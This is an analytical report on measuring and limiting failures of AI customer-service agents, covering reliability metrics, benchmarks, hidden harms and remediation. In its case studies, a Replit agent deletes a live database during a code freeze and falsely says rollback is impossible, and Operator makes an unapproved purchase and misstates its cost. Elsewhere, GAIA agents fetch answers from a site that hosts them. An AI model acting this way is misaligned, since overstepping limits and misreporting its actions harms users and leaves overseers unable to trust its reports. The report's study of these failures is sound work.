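| | Mix of actions | It takes the same kinds of steps each time |
| | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Each run costs about the same money and time |
| Robustness | Faults | The agent succeeds about as often when tools time out or return errors |
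| | Environment | It succeeds about as often when data formats or tool names change |
| | Wording | It succeeds about as often when the customer phrases the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | It is more confident about tasks it solved than about tasks it failed |
| | Brier score | Its confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
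| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | Its violations do little damage when they happen |

Outcome consistency shows whether an agent is steady or erratic. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{average over tasks of } (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or fails it in all five, but only 0.04 if the agent solves it in three. Over many runs, the erratic agent from the earlier example would score 0.64 and the steady one 1. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this metric would have exposed New York City's business chatbot before its release. They didn't run the test on the chatbot, but its conflicting answers to The Markup's repeated question are consistent with their argument.

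The first version of this metric mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. A task with four successes out of five scored 0, when it should have scored 0.36. Four outside readers noticed the error independently, according to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where the same research group publishes its results. The published paper uses the corrected formula, but figures from the earlier preprint make agents look less consistent than they are.

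For calibration, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it got the task right. They sort the N answers into B groups by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence c̄ with its success rate ȳ:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

Here n is the number of answers in a group. An agent that is always 90% confident and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.7.

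An agent that reports 70% confidence after every conversation, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint about which conversations need a person. That takes discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Some deployers, including Nubank, rely on this ability when they use low confidence to trigger a handoff. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models the stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out the failures, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had modest ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also does better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.72 in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5* results. This means that, given a random success and a random failure, the agent was more confident about the success 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A deployer that relies on this signal alone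 will miss many of the conversations that should go to an employee.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, with a formula from classical risk analysis:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. To calculate harm severity, the researchers give the worst violation in each task that has one a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, then subtract the average weight from 1. The rules for τ-bench cover unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, exposure of personal data, and exceptions made because a customer pleads or threatens. GPT-4o reads the transcripts and decides whether the agent broke a rule. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common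 violation in every model, which is a problem for companies that want agents to handle these transactions.

GPT-5.5 scores 0.936 for compliance and 0.40 for harm severity, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96. Even with that high score, the agent broke a rule in about one task out of sixteen. Averaging also hides rare but disastrous failures. If an agent behaves well 99 times and then gives a stranger access to someone's account, the 99 good conversations don't make up for it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard limit that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores. Their safety score is itself an average, so a deployer would still want to read the worst transcripts.

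### Has reliability risen more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, such as finding a fact on the web or in a spreadsheet. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the requests, changed the data formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing.

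In the Princeton HAL tracker, accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% for the weakest model to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

Comparing three models shows where the gains on the airline tasks came from. The figures are from Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*, and from the GPT-5.5 results.

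| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Reliability rises slowly partly because of the scale. Claude 3 Haiku fails four tasks out of five and breaks a rule in most of them, but its overall reliability is 0.70, which leaves limited room for improvement. The score is this high partly because the model fails the same tasks nearly every time. Its robustness is also high, because rewording a request can hardly lower such a low success rate. The two trends look more alike when measured by the distance left to a perfect score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, failures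 fell by almost three quarters, and the shortfall in reliability fell by a little over 60%.

The finding about consistency is better supported. The formula treats an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks the same way as one that solves four fifths, so the scores of 0.76 and 0.83 are a fair comparison, and the gain over two years is small. Princeton HAL notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs.

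GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 implies that two of its runs at the same task end differently about 11% of the time. If its failures were spread evenly over all the tasks, that figure would be about 33%. GPT-5.5 is therefore closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, and a deployer could find many of its weak spots by running each test several times.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will guarantee reliability only if their accuracy is perfect, and that current agents are far from it. They are right about current agents, but rising accuracy limits how unreliable an agent can be well before it reaches 100%. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 92%, however its failures are distributed. They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool, but it matters for refunds, where two customers with the same claim should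 get the same answer.

The benchmark is a weaker part of the evidence. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. With 26 tasks left, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's score. In December 2025 the group also withdrew one agent's results from an older leaderboard because the agent's examples included tasks from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*. Agents working on GAIA sometimes went straight to a website that hosts the answers, until the researchers blocked it.

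The safety scores depend on grading by GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it grades. The researchers ran the models at the least random setting where they could, so agents in service may be less consistent. In late November 2026 the tracker included no model newer than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from May, so it can't show whether the strongest current models follow the same pattern.

### From benchmark to customer service

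Simulated customers are more predictable than real ones. Mei Davis knows what she wants, and her request has exactly one right answer. A real customer may give the wrong order number or change her mind halfway through. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), released in October, adds customers who behave emotionally, and lists only two of eleven earlier benchmarks as doing the same. Some real customers are also fraudsters. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, so a good score would not have ruled out the account thefts at Meta. Simulated customers can also make agents seem less reliable than they are. The one that hangs up too early lowers the agents' scores, but a real person with a cancelled flight would probably stay on the line.

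Deployers may also run cheaper or older models than those at the top of the rankings. On OpenRouter's airline test, GPT-5.1 costs $0.39 per task, while GLM 5.3 Flash costs less than one cent and scores 75.8%. Over a million conversations of that length, GPT-5.1 would cost $390,000 and GLM 5.3 Flash $9,000. A cheap model need not be much worse, but another in the same ranking, at a similar price, solves only 12% of the tasks. A company still running Claude 3 Haiku would have an agent that fails most of them. The same model can also score differently depending on which provider hosts it. A deployer therefore can't rely on the score of a famous model, or even on its own model's score from another provider's servers.

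Deployers can, however, make an agent more reliable by narrowing its task, which fits the *CRMArena-Pro* finding that agents did best on set workflows. Nubank, for example, hard-codes sequences of steps. A shop can also limit the refunds its agent can give, or give it no access to refunds. Benchmark designers also favour hard cases, with several requests at once and rules that conflict with what the customer wants, whereas many real customers just want to know where their parcel is. An agent that fails one airline task in five might fail far fewer of these simpler requests.

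How much each of these differences matters depends on the company. A shop that uses its agent only for parcel tracking may see far fewer failures than the benchmarks suggest, and a bank with thousands of pages of rules may see more. Benchmarks can help rule out a weak model and show where to look for trouble, but a deployer needs a trial with its own customers to measure its failure rate on real requests.

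Rabanser and colleagues add that the same failure rate can be acceptable in one job and unacceptable in another. A programmer reads an AI assistant's suggested code before running it, so an assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful. But nobody checks a refund before a support agent issues it. For work of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent unacceptable if it succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest of the time.

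## Why is the harm hard to see and count?

If nobody checks a refund before the agent issues it, someone has to catch any mistake afterwards. The customer might complain, the deployer might find the error in its own records, or a journalist or regulator might uncover it. Often nobody catches it, so the harm is never counted.

### Customers who give up

Suppose three customers ask a phone company's AI agent about a fee. Ana gets the right answer. Ben gets a wrong answer and believes it. Carla gets no useful answer and closes the window after ten minutes. None of them reaches an employee, so all three raise the containment rate by the same amount.

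An older Gartner survey suggests how wrong such a count can be. BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved* reports that some 73% of the 5,728 customers surveyed in December 2023 used self-service at some point. Self-service fully resolved only 14% of issues, and only 36% of those that customers called "very simple". Self-service also includes help pages and phone menus, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

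A deployer can look for customers who come back. If Carla phones about the same fee two days later, the chat probably didn't help her. But this check misses her if she gives up, and it misses Ben because he thinks he has his answer.

Disappointed customers also drop out of later statistics. In Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Suppose an agent helps 800 customers with parcel questions and fails 200 with billing disputes. The next month, they all have the same problems. The 800 return to the agent, but only 54 (27%) of the 200 do. The success rate rises from 80% to 94%, though the agent is no better. People don't always do what they say in surveys, so the real effect may be smaller.

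### Wrong answers that nobody questions

Customers ask about a rule because they don't know it, so they are poor judges of the answer. They can usually tell when a scripted chatbot has misunderstood them, because it shows them an irrelevant menu. A language model's mistakes are harder to notice, because a reply with the wrong refund window sounds as polite and confident as one with the right window.

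*Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in 2023 by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates banks and lenders, cites a comparison in which three early systems, including ChatGPT, often gave incorrect answers "undetectable by some users". Models make fewer mistakes now, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot, and someone who has had several correct answers from an agent has little reason to check the next. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he worried people would use their own judgement less as the models improved, though he also thought users were more capable than they often get credit for.

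Customers are also probably less likely to discover a wrongful refusal than a false promise. If an agent promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the customer finds out when the company refuses to pay, as Moffatt did with Air Canada. But a customer who is wrongly told that she has no right to a refund probably never asks for one, so published cases probably underrepresent wrongful refusals. A company that corrects its agent only after complaints or financial losses could even unintentionally make it wrongly refuse more often.

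### Disputes that a bank never records

The CFPB's report describes a form of this harm that can go unrecorded in a bank's files. Its figures are old, and the CFPB has archived its blog post on the subject with a warning that it may be outdated. In 2022, more than 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot, and the report cited a forecast of 110.9 million users by 2026. All ten of the largest commercial banks had chatbots. Many of these still followed scripts, and banks were just starting to experiment with language models.

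Suppose a customer sees a debit card charge that she doesn't recognise. She writes to her bank's chatbot, "I never bought anything from this shop." Under US rules on electronic payments, she generally has 60 days from the bank statement to report an error, and her report obliges the bank to investigate. But the CFPB warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. If she doesn't, it may just repeat the date, the amount and the name of the shop, which is the information she is disputing.

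She may take this as the bank's decision and drop the matter. The bank opens no file, and if a legal deadline has started to run, nobody there knows about it. An auditor who later checks how the bank handles disputes will pick cases from its list, which doesn't include hers. The bank may even report that disputes have fallen.

A January 2023 complaint to the CFPB describes something similar. A bank's chat service told a customer that it would open a dispute and that a conditional credit would arrive within 48 hours. Neither happened. When the customer tried again, a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened a dispute, then made the same promise. After another 48 hours, the customer was talking to a third agent. This customer noticed the failure because the promise came with a deadline. The "agents" may have been employees rather than software, and the CFPB warned that staff who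 follow a rigid script can miss disputes in the same way.

The CFPB did not estimate how often chatbots miss a dispute. Banks responded to its warning by pointing to customer satisfaction. FOX Business' *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots* cites an American Bankers Association survey in which 95% of account holders rated their bank's service as good or better. The survey doesn't contradict the CFPB, because most account holders probably have no dispute in a given year, and a customer who wrongly believes her bank looked into a charge might still rate its service as good.

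A current language model would probably recognise the $60 complaint as a dispute, however the customer worded it, but it would need a tool to open one. If the bank has given it access only to transaction records, it can apologise more politely than the old chatbot, but the customer still has no dispute on file.

### Losses too small to report

Many customers who notice a problem never tell the company. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Only 29% tell the company directly after a bad experience, 7.5 percentage points fewer than in 2021, and 30% say nothing at all. Qualtrics sells tools for collecting customer feedback, so it has an interest in this finding. The figures cover all bad experiences, not only those involving AI.

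As a rough calculation, suppose an agent has 100,000 conversations a month and harms 100 customers. If half of them realise it, and 29% of those complain, the company receives about 15 complaints. If it normally gets 1,000 complaints a month on all subjects, chance alone will often move that total by 30 or so, and the extra 15 won't stand out. Sorting the complaints by cause would help, but a customer who writes "you charged me the wrong fee" may not mention that she asked the agent first.

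If each of the 100 customers affected in a month loses $30, the losses at that rate total $36,000 a year. That might be enough for the company to have an engineer look into the fault, if it knew about the losses. For a single customer, $30 is hardly worth an hour on the phone, let alone a claim like Moffatt's.

Surveys can miscount losses because they rely on people knowing what caused them. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform. In it, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following an AI chatbot's financial advice. The question wasn't about support agents. Some people may also blame the chatbot for a bad investment they would have made anyway, while those who never discovered that its advice was wrong can't report a loss.

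### Records in different hands

A deployer can look for errors by comparing what its agent told customers with what then happened to their accounts. This is harder when two companies hold the records. In the kettle example, the vendor may store the conversation, while the shop's payment system stores the refunds. A vendor employee who reads "your refund is on its way" sees a polite and successful conversation, and the shop's accountant sees one of thousands of orders without a refund. Someone has to compare the two records to discover that the customer never got her money.

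Banks often rely on outside suppliers for their chatbots. The CFPB named Kasisto as a supplier to JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, and Interactions as a supplier to Citibank. Wells Fargo had announced a chatbot built on Google's cloud platform, and Truist one built on an Amazon product. The CFPB did not examine who kept which records. Using a vendor doesn't necessarily hide errors from the deployer, because a contract can give the deployer full access to the vendor's logs. Nobody seems to have measured how often errors go unseen. But deployers and vendors may share little information. In the Tessa case, the charity and its vendor disagreed about whether the charity had known about the new feature.

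Keeping more records also puts customers' data at risk. Customers type account details into chat windows, and the CFPB argued that companies should treat the logs as sensitive. It cited Ticketmaster UK, which had a supplier's chatbot on its payments page in 2018. Hackers inserted code on the supplier's servers that recorded what customers entered, and the attack affected 9.4 million people. A company can reduce this kind of risk by promptly deleting its chat logs, but it then loses the evidence of what its agent told people.

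When customers turn to an outside tool such as ChatGPT, the company may have no record of the conversation. Gartner found that the use of such tools for service problems had nearly doubled in a year. If such a tool wrongly tells a customer that a shop's refund period has ended, the shop sees only that she never asked for a refund.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a deployer does hold all the records, and its reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. They can still easily miss a rare failure. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful answer, an agent with 100,000 conversations a month harms about 100 people. The deployer picks 200 conversations at random and reads them. Each has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so the probability that all 200 are harmless is

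$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

In about four months out of five, the reviewers will find nothing wrong.

How much does a clean review tell the deployer, then? Let p be the true rate of harmful answers and n the number of conversations reviewed. The probability of finding none is (1 − p)^n. To see how high the rate could plausibly be, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

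When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. That leaves np ≈ 3, or

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, which for this agent would mean 1,500 harmed customers a month. (The 5% needs some care. A rate above 1.5% would produce a clean review less than 5% of the time. That isn't the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1.5%, which also depends on what the deployer knew beforehand.)

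By the same rule, the deployer has to review about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 1,000. At 200 reviews a month, this takes 15 months, and by then the agent has harmed about 1,500 people.

Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring how often failures happen. If the reviewers find three harmful answers in 3,000 conversations, the best estimate is 100 harmed customers a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 290. And reviewers miss some harmful answers. If they recognise only half, which is plausible when the answers are fluent and the policy is long, they need to read about 6,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

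A deployer that knows where to look can review far fewer conversations. Suppose all the harmful answers concern cancellation fees, which come up in 1% of conversations, and the agent gets one in ten of these wrong. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but checking 29 randomly chosen conversations about cancellation fees gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This works well for known weak spots, but to find failures nobody has thought of, the deployer needs either a very large random sample or software that reads every conversation and can itself make mistakes.

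### What customers report in surveys

Surveys can reach customers who never complained. In the Qualtrics survey, nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service said they saw no benefit from it, almost four times the figure for AI use in general. Customer Experience Dive quotes the answer as "did not provide any benefit at all".

This figure, which Qualtrics calls a failure rate, measures customers' disappointment. A customer may see no benefit when an agent correctly refuses a refund, while Ben, who believed the wrong fee, would probably say the agent had helped him. Qualtrics doesn't state in its announcement how many of the 20,000 respondents had used AI service. Willing's *Qualtrics Finds Cynicism Around AI Threatens Customer Loyalty* reports that around 80% of the British respondents had not used it recently. If that held in every country, the finding would rest on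 about 4,000 people, which is still plenty. Overall satisfaction in the same survey rose by about three points to 79%, despite any disappointment AI caused.

In another survey, YouGov polled more than 4,700 consumers in North America and the UK for Pegasystems, a software company. According to Channel Dive, 46% said that AI customer service "rarely" or "never" leads to successful outcomes. The question was about AI service in general, and people could answer it based on reputation, so the result can't show that 46% of conversations fail.

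Gartner (2023) is more useful in one respect, because it reports results by type of request. It surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023. Among those who had used a chatbot at some stage, 58% of customers with a return or cancellation got it resolved, but only 17% of those with a billing dispute did. An employee may have resolved some of these cases after the chatbot failed. Most of the chatbots were probably scripted, since ChatGPT had just come out.

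The exact percentages may also rest on very few people. Gartner reports that 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, and 8% of 497 is about 40. If the resolution rates come from those 40, each kind of request involved only a handful of people. Gartner's announcement doesn't give these numbers, and the 497 may all have been chatbot users from a larger survey. A large gap is still plausible, because a return usually follows a fixed procedure, while someone has to investigate a billing dispute.

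Customers were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute, so they apparently couldn't tell which kind of request it would handle badly. A company that looks only at its average resolution rate can also miss the difference. If it had nine returns for every billing dispute, that average would be 54% based on Gartner's figures. If the chatbot then stopped resolving billing disputes altogether, the average would fall by less than two points.

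### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public. Its editors group reports about the same event into one incident and record who allegedly built the system, who deployed it and who suffered the harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards around the world.

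Both can show a company what could go wrong before it releases its own agent, as Cursor's invented policy does. But they rely mainly on published reports, so they share the gaps in those reports. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only part of what happens. A simple count also doesn't show the size of each incident. A dispute over one traveller's refund counts as one incident, and so does a fault that exposes 20,000 Instagram accounts.

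Like single case reports, the databases can't show how often agents fail, and a rising count is hard to interpret too. If recorded customer service incidents double in a year, the agents may have become worse, there may be twice as many of them, or more reporters may be looking for such stories.

Customers can complain directly to the CFPB's public database, without needing a reporter to take an interest. But the database covers only financial companies, and customers have to know that something went wrong before they can complain. To report a failure of an AI agent, they also have to know that they were dealing with one, and the Verizon customer who recognised ChatGPT's style could only guess. New York City's proposed rule of October 2026 would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI agent, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer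 service chatbots*. The city supported its proposal with new research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy (Protect Borrowers, *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses*, 2026).

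## Why is the harm hard to undo?

Suppose a phone company discovers that its agent has been misquoting cancellation fees since March. It can restore an earlier version within minutes, or switch the agent off and send every customer to an employee. Either step is a rollback, which protects future customers but doesn't help those who already cancelled, or stayed, because of the wrong fee. Helping them requires remediation, which means the company has to find them, work out what each one lost, and put it right.

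Companies seem to roll back AI agents often. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) describes a May survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries. Of the companies that had deployed AI agents in customer communications, 74% had shut them down or rolled them back. Many of these agents later went back into service, so the figure is weak evidence of lasting failure. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the companies then tried to identify customers who should be compensated.

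The table lists four kinds of effect that outlast a rollback, from easiest to hardest to reverse. This order is typical, but the worst effects of any kind can be permanent.

| Effect | What the deployer can do | What it often can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Restore records from a backup, return payments | An email someone has read, a seat someone else has bought |
| Lost staff | Hire again, over weeks or months | The experience of those who left, the customers who needed them meanwhile |
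| Lost trust | Improve the agent, offer an easy way to reach a person | Customers who no longer try the agent |
| Reliance and disclosure | Pay compensation, if it can find the customer | A missed deadline that another company set, private data that a stranger has seen |

### Actions

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it during a "code freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything in the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Customer support agents can also have the power to change live records.

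The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway, and wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback returns the whole app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin got his data back because Replit had built the checkpoints beforehand. Another customer might have believed the agent and started again without the data.

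Rolling back to even a good checkpoint discards every change made after it. A shop that restores Monday's database on Wednesday also loses two days of genuine orders, unless it has kept a separate record of them. Some errors will also have spread beyond the database by then. If an agent wrongly marks a bill as unpaid and the shop's software passes the debt to a collection agency overnight, the shop can correct its own record, but the agency will still pursue the customer.

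In *Remediation*, Vanlightly compares Replit with a case in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, lost a user's files. The user had asked it to move them into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and each move command destroyed a file. When the user asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that an agent that is mistaken about what it has done may be the wrong tool to repair the damage and could make it worse. An AI support agent acting on the false assumption that it had issued a refund would have the same difficulty.

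OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was a consumer agent that used a web browser for its owner. Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase.

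The eggs cost $13.19. According to his article, which the NZ Herald republished, a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported it as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask the user before any purchase. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in the company's tests, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, so a purchase without permission was unlikely but not extremely rare. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and promised stricter confirmation requirements.

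The eggs arrived at Fowler's door, and his article mentions no refund. Replit controlled both the agent and the database, so it could offer a way to restore the data. But Operator's mistaken order had gone through a delivery service, a grocer and a courier, who had all filled it as placed. A refund would have returned Fowler's $31.43 but shifted the cost to someone else.

### Lost staff

A company that has cut its support staff can no longer fall back on them when the agent fails, and it has fewer people to find the customers the agent harmed. Two companies that returned to human service show how much of this capacity a company can recover, although both dispute parts of the usual account of what happened.

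Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna (2024) said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. It reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna also stopped hiring. By December its own headcount had fallen 22% to 3,500, mostly because people left, according to Fortune (2024).

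In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company was recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who choose when to log in, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outside firms. Siemiatkowski rejected the many headlines declaring that Klarna's AI experiment had failed, and said the company was giving AI more work (OODA Loop, *Klarna CEO*). By November Klarna credited its assistant with the work of 853 agents and savings of about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

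An analyst quoted by CX Dive said that Klarna had laid off people with "institutional knowledge" and that customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. In February 2026 its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, said that nobody had lost their job, because the human agents worked for outside firms and moved to other clients. He also conceded that there had been "too much focus on cost", according to CX Dive.

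These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An assistant can answer "did I pay?" well while customers with harder problems get poor service, and the average satisfaction score may barely change. Even if the outside agents all found other work, Klarna lost their knowledge of the company. It found an unusual way to replace that knowledge. It began hiring its "most passionate" customers, who already know the product, as Mitchell (2026) describes in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*. Siemiatkowski says that satisfaction with them is "through the roof". A company with less devoted customers, or one whose staff need years of training, might find it harder to recover.

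Klarna has since given AI more to do. In November 2026 it launched a consumer agent that can buy products and handle returns, but only for a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). This at least limits how many mistaken purchases anyone would have to undo.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia halted its AI-driven job cuts within weeks of announcing them. In July 2025 it had told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff disagreed, and the union says in *WIN* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

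The bank and the union could both have been right. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, employees would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to share its call figures.

In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts. The employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout. The bank apologised to them and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

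The bank could restore these jobs so easily because the mistake came to light while the employees were apparently still there, and because the cuts affected only 45 of its 2,400 contact centre workers. Had it come to light six months later, many of the 45 would probably have found other jobs. The union points out that the reversal couldn't undo the weeks that people, some with decades at the bank, spent worrying about paying their bills.

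Commonwealth Bank is still using AI in customer service. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports on the wider use of an agent that connects customers to the appropriate support. Job cuts also remain a public issue. In November 2026, the heads of Australia's four biggest banks, including Commonwealth Bank, faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job losses to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

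### Lost trust

A company can hire new staff, but it can't make disappointed customers use its chatbot again. One bad experience can put a customer off even if the chatbot later improves. In Gartner's 2026 survey, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, a finding Gartner calls a "leaky bucket".

Suppose 10,000 people contact a company's agent once a year, it fails a tenth of its users each year, and 73% of those never use it again. After three years, about 2,000 people have stopped using it. If the company then installs a far better agent, these customers won't notice, because they now call an employee instead. Gartner also asked about chatbots in general, so a bad agent at one company may discourage people from using a good one at another.

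That calculation relies on what customers say about chatbots, which is a poor guide to what they do. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been open to using a chatbot if one had been available, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. Gartner attributes the gap to past bad experiences. Those probably explain some of it, but part of the gap may have nothing to do with trust, since customers can't use a chatbot that isn't available.

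The 27% could be too high or too low. Some customers who swear never to use a chatbot again will use one anyway when the phone queue is an hour long. Lemkin said he would "never trust" Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, but within days he described the episode to Fortune as "important steps on a journey". Other customers may say they would give a chatbot a second chance, then pick up the phone out of habit.

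An older survey suggests that many customers already had little trust in service chatbots. In 2023 Gartner found that just 25% of those who had used a chatbot in their latest service contact, including people with good experiences, would use it again. This distrust doesn't seem to extend to AI in general, since many customers already take service problems to outside AI tools. A company that offers a reliable agent may therefore win some of them back, but neither survey followed customers over time to see how many return.

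### Reliance and disclosure

An agent that only answers questions doesn't change the company's records, so a rollback has nothing to restore. The harm comes from what the customer did, or failed to do, because of the answer.

Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that she has two years to claim under the manufacturer's warranty on her washing machine, when the limit is one year. The machine breaks in month ten, but she is busy and files her claim in month fourteen. The shop can correct its agent, but it can't make the manufacturer accept a late claim. It could pay for the repair itself, as Air Canada eventually had to pay Moffatt. But Moffatt had a screenshot and knew how much money was at stake. The washing machine's owner may not remember where she read about the two years, and the shop doesn't know that she was misled.

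The customer may also have lost other options. Someone who turns down a cheaper hotel because an agent promised free parking can get the parking fee refunded, but the cheaper room is no longer available. If a wrong answer makes someone miss a funeral, no payment will make up for it.

Disclosure is even harder to reverse. Vanlightly writes that once the wrong person has read an email, "it can't be unread". How much this matters depends on the data. If an agent reveals a card number, the bank can issue a new card within days, but a person can't replace a medical diagnosis. If an agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner who impersonates her, she may have to move again. When a support agent lets a stranger into an account, as Meta's did, the company can return the account to its owner but can't take back any private messages the stranger has read or copied.

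### Are most errors small and refundable?

Many customer service mistakes are small, and a refund fixes them. If the kettle shop's agent pays back $40 instead of $45, the shop's records show the difference, and the shop can send the missing $5 a week later with an apology, so the customer loses almost nothing. For tasks like this, a company can reasonably accept some errors in exchange for faster service, as it accepts them from its employees.

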